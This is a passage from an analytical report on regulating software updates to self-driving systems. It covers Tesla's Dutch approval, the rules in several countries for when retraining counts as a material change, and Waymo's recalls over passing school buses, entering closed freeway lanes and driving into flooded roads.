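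In North America, Tesla reports 40 to 69 per cent fewer major collisions than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. But RDW warns that the US and EU versions are not comparable. Tesla calls its comparisons observational associations rather than estimates of cause and effect. Its fleet-wide studies also don't control for how often cars faced difficult situations such as construction zones.

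For the speed exemption, Tesla examined 708 randomly selected European samples in which the system exceeded the detected limit. In 98 per cent of the high-speed cases, the car drove no faster than the median speed of surrounding traffic. Keeping pace with other drivers does not establish that speeding was safe.

In June, independent researchers told Reuters that the safety statistics Tesla gave RDW amounted to misleading marketing (NL Times, *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process*, 2026). The Dutch infrastructure minister refused to pause or reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*, 2026). RDW replied that it had compared European test cars using the system with recent Teslas without it, and that its own experts had reviewed Tesla's analysis.

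That reply answers the objection to relying on US data, but outsiders can't check it. RDW says commercial confidentiality limits what it can publish. In *Questions regarding the Approval of FSD Supervised*, the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, asked whether RDW could publish the evidence that the system improves safety, particularly beyond the benefit of crash-avoidance systems the EU already requires.

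RDW also reported that nearly 40,000 equipped Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres, or 15 million miles, "without any relevant incidents", but it didn't define "relevant". At the rate Moravy gave for North America, one major collision every 5.1 million miles, there would be about three over that distance on average, and about a 5 per cent chance of none. Dutch roads may be safer, or RDW may have left out collisions it didn't attribute to the system.

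### How RDW handled later versions

RDW raised the reporting frequency from yearly to monthly after the approval. In November 2026 it approved two sets of changes for cars with Tesla's newer computer.

| Date announced or approved | Main changes | What RDW reported |
|---|---|---|
| November 3 | New name, Tesla Assisted Driving; maximum speed margin cut from 50 to 10 per cent above the limit and reset to zero at every start | Minor changes; approval remains valid on the same conditions |
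| November 16 | Earlier attention warnings; hands on the wheel above 130 km/h; improvements to the underlying driving model | Tests on its track and public roads found no adverse effects |

The first set of changes included two that Germany had sought, according to Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026). Tesla then delivered the new speed limit in version 2026.39.100 without mentioning it in the release notes, according to IT之家's *特斯拉欧洲版 FSD 再加安全限制*. That article also describes the second set and says RDW let Tesla decide when to release it. Playtech's *Tesla îți cere mâinile pe volan peste 130 km/h în Europa* gives the date of the second approval.

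An authority can check a lower speed margin by setting the car to its maximum and watching the speedometer. A changed driving model is much harder to check because retraining can have side effects. The published accounts omit how many runs RDW made with the new model and whether RDW ran the old one through the same situations.

Regulation 156 requires a manufacturer to return to the approval authority only with updates that affect the approval. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, tested these two updates, but TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish* states that a European authority tests every update before release.

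The system the EU may authorise is no longer quite the one RDW approved in April. By November 19, twelve member states, including the Netherlands, allowed it on their roads. The EU's technical committee planned to discuss it on December 15 and possibly vote, according to Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026). Authorisation needs the support of at least 15 states with 65 per cent of the EU's population, and the twelve states have 28.6 per cent.

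*Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi, 2026) reports that the Netherlands submitted a revised list of changes on November 10, and that the European Commission still considered technical changes necessary. If the committee rejects the proposal, the national approvals lapse after six months.

### China, the United Kingdom and California

China requires approval before sale and also controls individual updates. Its mandatory standard GB 44496-2024, which resembles Regulation 156, has applied to new vehicle types since January 1, 2026. A February 2025 notice also requires manufacturers to file their over-the-air updates with the industry ministry and to get permission before changing approved technical parameters. If an update fixes a safety defect, the recall rules also apply.

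In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a scheme for authorising vehicles that can drive themselves. The company responsible for an authorised vehicle must ensure that it continues to drive safely and lawfully, including after an update. Ministers can change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The government plans to implement the full scheme in the second half of 2027, so developers do not yet know exactly how it will treat updates.

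California requires a permit to test or deploy autonomous vehicles, and a developer must apply to amend it before making certain changes, such as expanding the operating domain. Retraining a policy for the same roads doesn't automatically require a new permit. Supervised driver assistance falls outside these rules, so a developer may need a permit to use a network in a driverless taxi but not to use a similar one in a customer's supervised car.

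### When is a retrained policy a material change?

A change is material if the evidence behind a system's approval no longer covers the system after the change. Regulation 156 uses a similar criterion, requiring manufacturers to assess whether earlier test results still apply, but it doesn't specify how to do this for a retrained network.

Under a strict reading of the test, every retraining counts as material, because the results came from different weights. Authorities would then have to review many candidates that drive almost exactly like their predecessors. Under a looser reading, only the system's functions and documents matter, and these usually stay the same after retraining. That reading would let through the hypothetical candidate that drives past school buses, because it has the same functions and operating domain as the current version.

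Judging an update by the vehicle's behaviour makes more sense. The manufacturer can run the approved version and the candidate through the same approval tests and a wider test suite. The change would be material if the tests confirmed a new failure of a legal requirement or a loss of safety margin beyond a limit set beforehand. New functions, new hardware or a larger operating domain would make it material whatever the test results.

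Each update has to be compared with the version that the authority last tested. If ten updates each reduce a braking margin by 5 per cent, each change looks minor, but together they remove 40 per cent of the margin.

### Can an authority test the policy itself?

RDW's tests show that an authority can test a learned policy, but only in a limited number of situations. If a policy passed 1,000 independent runs without a failure, its failure rate in situations of that kind could still be as high as 0.3 per cent under the 3/n rule.

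Suppose an authority tests the school-bus candidate, which violates the law in 6 per cent of encounters with school buses. If 20 of the authority's 1,000 runs involve school buses, it has a 71 per cent chance of seeing at least one violation. If it makes only 100 runs for an update, two of them with school buses, the chance falls to 12 per cent. Simulation allows far more runs, but if the authority uses the manufacturer's simulator, any errors in the simulator will affect the authority's results too.

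An audit covers more of the manufacturer's work but shows less about how the car drives. A company can document every version and complete every planned test even if none of those tests includes a school bus. An auditor would find the process in order unless they asked about that gap.

An authority can get more from both methods by combining them. It can record the fingerprint of the finished weights, then choose test scenarios that the developer hasn't seen. It can require results for both versions in every scenario and repeat a sample of the tests on a track. This still requires the authority to have enough engineers and the manufacturer to hand over the individual failures as well as the totals.

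Prior review also delays corrections. If an update fixes the fault that occurs 42 times a week in the invented fleet, the fault would occur 168 more times during a four-week review. Without a review, the fleet could receive the school-bus candidate and commit about 50 violations a week until somebody noticed. An authority could let manufacturers release simple restrictions, such as a lower maximum speed, immediately and review them afterwards, but test new weights before release.

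Monthly reports are too slow to replace that testing, because the fleet could pass more than 200 stopped school buses between reports.

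## Finding and correcting a harmful change after release

A school bus driver reports that a driverless car passed her bus while the stop arm was out. From this one event, with a place and a rough time, engineers have to work out whether the latest update caused it, how often the same thing happens elsewhere, and what the cars should do in the meantime.

### From one report to a checked correction

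Suppose the car belongs to the invented fleet of 3,000, and the developer has released the faulty candidate, which makes cars illegally pass stopped school buses in 6 per cent of encounters.

Engineers start by saving the car's log before the car overwrites it. They load the scene into the simulator and have the released version drive it many times with small variations. If the version fails as often in the simulator as it does on the road, there is a 99.8 per cent chance that the fault will appear at least once in 100 runs. If the fault never appears, they should suspect that the simulator leaves something out, such as a delay in the car's computer or a person giving the car advice.

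Then they run older releases through the same scene. With 15 older releases, they can test the middle one, discard the half that can't contain the first faulty version, and repeat. Four rounds are enough, provided that the fault stayed in every release after the one that introduced it. The pattern across versions shows what kind of problem they have:

| | Releases before the update | The update | After a correction |
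|---|---|---|---|
| New regression | Pass | Fails | Passes, if the correction works |
| Old gap, newly exposed | Fail | Fails | Passes, if the correction works |
| Correction that did not hold | Pass or fail | Fails | Still fails |

An old gap in the policy can look new when the fleet moves into places where the situation it handles badly is common. Rolling back won't help in that case, because the earlier version has the same gap.

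The fleet meets about 840 stopped school buses a week, so the fault causes about 50 violations a week. If the update has been out for three weeks and the developer has received three complaints, people have reported about 2 per cent of roughly 150 violations. Engineers should therefore search the logs for every encounter with a stopped school bus instead of waiting for more complaints.

While engineers look for the cause, they can return the cars to an earlier version of the policy or keep them away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times. A restriction can fail like any other change, so before relying on it, they should check how many of the known events it would have prevented.

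The correction then goes through the same case-by-case comparison as any other update, including school-bus scenes that nobody used to develop it.

After the release, engineers have to check that the correction worked on the road. If it removes 95 per cent of the violations, about 2.5 a week remain, and the chance of a first week without any is 8 per cent. If it removes 99 per cent, that chance is about 60 per cent. By the 3/n rule, it takes 3,000 encounters without a violation to put the upper limit on the violation rate at one in 1,000. The whole fleet needs about three and a half weeks of term time to have that many encounters.

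### The update that sent Waymo's cars past school buses

Waymo describes a real fault of this kind in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the recall report mentioned earlier that covers 3,067 driving systems. Waymo's cars have features for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, a group that includes public buses and school buses. The release of August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the following could happen:

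1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with its red lights flashing.
2. The software classified the car as possibly blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. It ranked clearing the way above staying stopped.
4. The car drove on while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out.

Waymo wrote that the features for clearing the way already existed, but that the behaviour "only manifested" with the August release. By that account, it was a new regression caused by an old rule combined with a new prediction method. The new method may well have predicted other vehicles better on average, so it could have passed a test of its predictions alone.

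Two details suggest that the cars also had an older problem. Waymo's engineers found the cause while analysing "increased rates" of cars passing school buses, which implies that cars had passed them before, only less often. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases in that city since May, three months before the release. The newspaper dates only the latest of the six, and the early ones may have had a different cause. Most likely, the cars already had a weakness around school buses, and the release added a new way for them to fail.

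Engineers could have looked for the new part with little effort in an open-loop test, by running both releases on recordings of stopped school buses and counting how often each one classified the car as blocking somebody. A jump in that count would have been a warning. A closed-loop test could then have shown whether the car drove off, as long as the simulated bus kept its lights on long enough. Both releases would have passed a test that ended when the car first stopped. Road testing may have helped less than usual, because much of it presumably fell in the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

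Waymo's monitoring detected the first known event soon after the release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On September 22 a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm folded in. Engineers identified the cause in October. On October 30 Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release. The company installed it in stages between November 5 and 17, by which time the fault had been on the road for about nine weeks.

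NHTSA estimated that the fleet drove about two million miles a week, so the cars covered at most 18 million miles with the fault. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to it, or one per 1.5 million miles. If the update had gone first to 5 per cent of the cars, they would have driven 100,000 miles a week and received, on average, about one citation every 15 weeks. Citations would therefore have been far too infrequent to use in deciding whether to stop a staged rollout. When NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a media report of one case in Atlanta, it considered other incidents likely because the fleet drove so many miles.

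Waymo's chronology includes no restriction on where or when the cars could drive during those weeks. The Austin school district asked the company to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Stopping for those hours, more than eight each school day, would have cost Waymo a lot of business, but it would also have prevented a violation at 7:55 one morning the following January.

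The corrected software no longer ranks clearing the way above staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo reported "successful validation" without describing the tests. Installation began six days after the committee's decision, though engineers may have started testing earlier. A change in priorities also needs tests for side effects, such as what the car does if an ambulance comes up behind it while it is stopped for a school bus.

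### Violations before and after the correction

School districts, Waymo and NHTSA have counted different things, so the counts below don't add up to a total.

| Period | Counted by | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| May to November 11, 2025 | Atlanta's school district | 6 |
| School year up to the district's letter to NHTSA, autumn 2025 | Austin's school district | 19 |
| September 25 to November 14, 2025 | Waymo | 12 citations linked to the fault |
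| School year to December 1, 2025 | Austin's school district | 20 |
| January 12 and 14, 2026 | Austin's school district | 2 |
| Since March 2026 | Waymo | No citations |

Five of the 19 illegal school bus passes in Austin happened in November, after Waymo had told the school district about a software update, the district said, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of those cars may not have had the correction yet, since Waymo didn't finish installing it until November 17. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, nevertheless told KSAT in December that the updates had brought performance "to a level better than human drivers".

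Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass stopped school buses, but the company didn't publish that rate or the rate for its own vehicles. The comparison is probably less demanding than it sounds, because people pass stopped buses fairly often. It's also the wrong standard, because passing a stopped bus is illegal for every driver, however often others do it.

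The January 12 case shows how a violation can recur after a correction. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate. An empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus before any other vehicle did. It sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers passed the same bus, and nobody crashed.

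The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. On this account, though, the car broke the law because an assistant answered its question wrongly, not because its software judged that it was in the way, so the November correction may have worked as designed. Simulated tests of the driving software wouldn't reveal this weakness unless they included the assistant's answer. If assistants answered 1 per cent of such questions wrongly and the fleet sent them 200 a week, two cars a week would pass a bus illegally even if the software never made a mistake of its own. A developer can measure the error rate by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into the assistants' normal work.

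Two days later another Waymo car passed a bus on a special-needs route. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* gives its number as RQ26006 and its opening date as November 6. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's reason, that "a majority of incidents" came after the remedy date.

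Most incidents can fall after the remedy even if it reduced their frequency, because the later period is much longer. Suppose NHTSA's list had 25 incidents from the 13 school weeks before November 17, 2025 and 30 from the 35 or so school weeks since. Then 55 per cent would have come after the remedy, even though the weekly number fell from 1.9 to 0.9. Waymo's fleet also drove more miles in the later period, so the rate per mile would have fallen further. The agency's statement is therefore compatible with a correction that removed more than half of the violations, but not with one that stopped them all.

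Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). In the autumn of 2025, its cars were committing about 1.5 violations a week in Austin, according to Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* (2025). At that rate, they would have committed about 30 in Austin alone during the roughly 20 school weeks from April to early November. Having none would be evidence of a real improvement, provided that the district kept reporting violations and the cars kept driving near its buses. But the improvement would then date from the spring of 2026, months after the correction that Waymo had reported as the remedy.

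### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes in the spring of 2026, received a correction, and did it again in the autumn.

| Date in 2026 | Entries into closed lanes or work zones | Response |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | 6 in Phoenix | Freeway restrictions until interim measures were in place |
| May 18 | 7 in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo stops freeway trips |
| June 16 to 29 | – | New software on every driverless car; freeway trips resume from June 25 |
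| October 1 to November 6 | 8 | Waymo narrows where the cars may drive |
| November 9 | 3 | California bans driverless freeway driving on November 11; Waymo then stops it nationwide |
| November 19 | – | Waymo files recall 26E086 without a final remedy |

In the spring failures, the cars drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix and between the cones marking off a lane in the Bay Area. Waymo attributed the Bay Area failures to software that did not recognise the construction zone, ranked other freeway hazards above it, or both.

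Waymo filed the first version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) on June 17 and promised to update it after deploying a remedy. In an amended version of July 2, it reported that it had begun updating the cars on June 16 and begun resuming freeway trips on June 25. Every driverless car had the new software by June 29, but Waymo doesn't state whether it kept cars without the software off the freeways between June 25 and June 29. Freeway trips had still not resumed in the Bay Area on July 30, when Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* that they would return within days.

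The recall covers software going back to March 2022, so the spring entries look like an old gap rather than a regression. Waymo began offering freeway trips only in 2025, and the cars then met closures they had seldom handled without a driver. Engineers could have tested for the gap by placing a hazard beside a closed lane, such as a lorry drifting out of the open lane, so that the closed lane looked like the safest way out. The software could have passed a test with cones on an otherwise empty road despite the gap.

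The June software was meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. The eight entries in October and early November, which involved both fifth- and sixth-generation systems, show that this wasn't enough. The November recall starts its count on October 1, more than three months after the first cars returned to freeways, so the correction may have worked at first and been undone by a later release. It may also have been too narrow from the start, with the cars meeting few difficult closures over the summer. Engineers can find out which by running the June and October releases through the same closures. If only the October release fails, a later change undid the correction, and if both fail, the correction was too narrow from the start.

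On November 6, Waymo changed its cars' operating domain to reduce their exposure to closed lanes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) calls this change a software update. Three days later, three cars still drove through areas closed off by cones, *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (Infobae, 2026) reports. Waymo could have replayed the eight earlier entries with the new restriction in force. If the restriction would have prevented only five of them, for example, Waymo could have expected more entries.

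Three days without an entry wouldn't have shown that the restriction worked, either. Eight entries in 37 days is an average of about 0.65 every three days, so there was about a 50 per cent chance of seeing none even without the restriction. The chance was probably higher, because entries tend to come in groups. Seven happened on one day in May and five on one day in April. When cars share a policy, a badly marked closure may trap each one that arrives, so a developer should also measure how quickly it can close a lane to the whole fleet after the first car enters.

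California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted Waymo's permit on November 11 and announced the restriction on November 17. It called the driverless cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered work zones with people and equipment in them, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The DMV said the November incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective actions taken after the May incidents.

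The DMV cited two incidents, which *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) dates to November 5 and 6. In the first, three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. Going by those dates, they are among the eight entries and are not the three from November 9. In the second, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The June software had improved the response to emergency vehicles only when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. Police can slow traffic anywhere, so a test of the June correction should have included patrol cars on an open freeway.

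The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo says it is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. It filed recall 26E086 on November 19 while the remedy was still in development, The Straits Times reported, and has suspended freeway service for now. A company spokesperson told Gizmodo, in a statement Wilkins quotes, that the recalls were "standard steps" in validating and refining the technology. Stopping freeway trips is a reliable interim measure, but this was the second halt in six months for much the same failure. The DMV would be right to ask for results from road closures that Waymo did not use to develop the new correction.

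### Flooded roads and a hidden police officer

In the flooding case, on April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car detected water that might be too deep on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The car would have passed a test that checked only whether it detected the water. The recall covers software back to March 2022, so this too looks like an old gap. A closed-loop test that put water across the whole road and required the car to stop could have exposed it.

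Waymo's same-day restriction relied on weather rules and changes to the cars' maps. NHTSA acknowledged the recall but told Waymo to file an amended report, because the company hadn't yet described a final remedy. SFist (2026) reported that Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas about two weeks after the recall, because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas. The first restriction was either too loose or, because it covered only faster roads, too narrow. Engineers can test such a rule before a storm by applying it to past weather and flood reports and counting the flooded roads it would have left open.

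The second recall of November 19, numbered 26E087, concerns a crash on May 8, 2026 at a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), the car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

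The car had recognised the officer's hand signal but stopped obeying it once the officer was out of sight. The accounts of the recall don't tie this to a particular release, so it was probably another old flaw. A hand-signal test would miss it if the officer stayed visible throughout. To catch it, engineers would have to hide the officer for two, five and ten seconds and check that the car stays where it is. Waymo began sending out a correction in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on November 6.

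### A fault that Tesla found overnight

When Full Self-Driving Beta 10.3 caused needless emergency braking in October 2021, Tesla sent out a correction about a day after the first complaints. Waymo began installing a correction 44 days after its first known school-bus event.

The kind of fault explains much of the difference. A driver notices at once when her car brakes hard for no reason, but a robotaxi can pull away from a school bus a few seconds too early without anyone noticing, especially if the car is empty. The Tesla fault was a regression that appeared when a parked car woke from its low-power state. Engineers could have looked for it by parking many test cars that run the new version, waiting until their chips went to sleep, and then driving off.

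### Waymo's crash record

Waymo answers criticism of these failures partly with its crash record. In its latest figures, relayed by Potter, Waymo says its cars have had 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers across all its driverless miles. In December 2025 it claimed 91 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) added that separate analyses by the website Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI supported the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers.

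The Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data for *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Its crashes in Los Angeles still tripled last year because the company put more cars on the road, so raw counts can make its record look worse than it is. According to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026), Waymo's cars were in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes California had recorded in 2026 by November 19, but that figure doesn't account for how many miles each company drove or who caused the crashes.

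Together, these results are good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than people do, though the largest numbers come from Waymo itself. They also support narrow restrictions over stopping the whole service, since a full stop would leave some passengers traveling with human drivers. But a reviewer can learn almost nothing about these updates from the crash figures, which combine miles from many releases. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or the autumn freeway entries, so neither adds to those figures.

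Peña wrote in January 2026 that Waymo's cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" (quoted in Education Week, 2026). If Waymo published the number of encounters with stopped buses and the number of violations for each release, outsiders could see whether the November correction had worked and which later release, if any, ended the violations.
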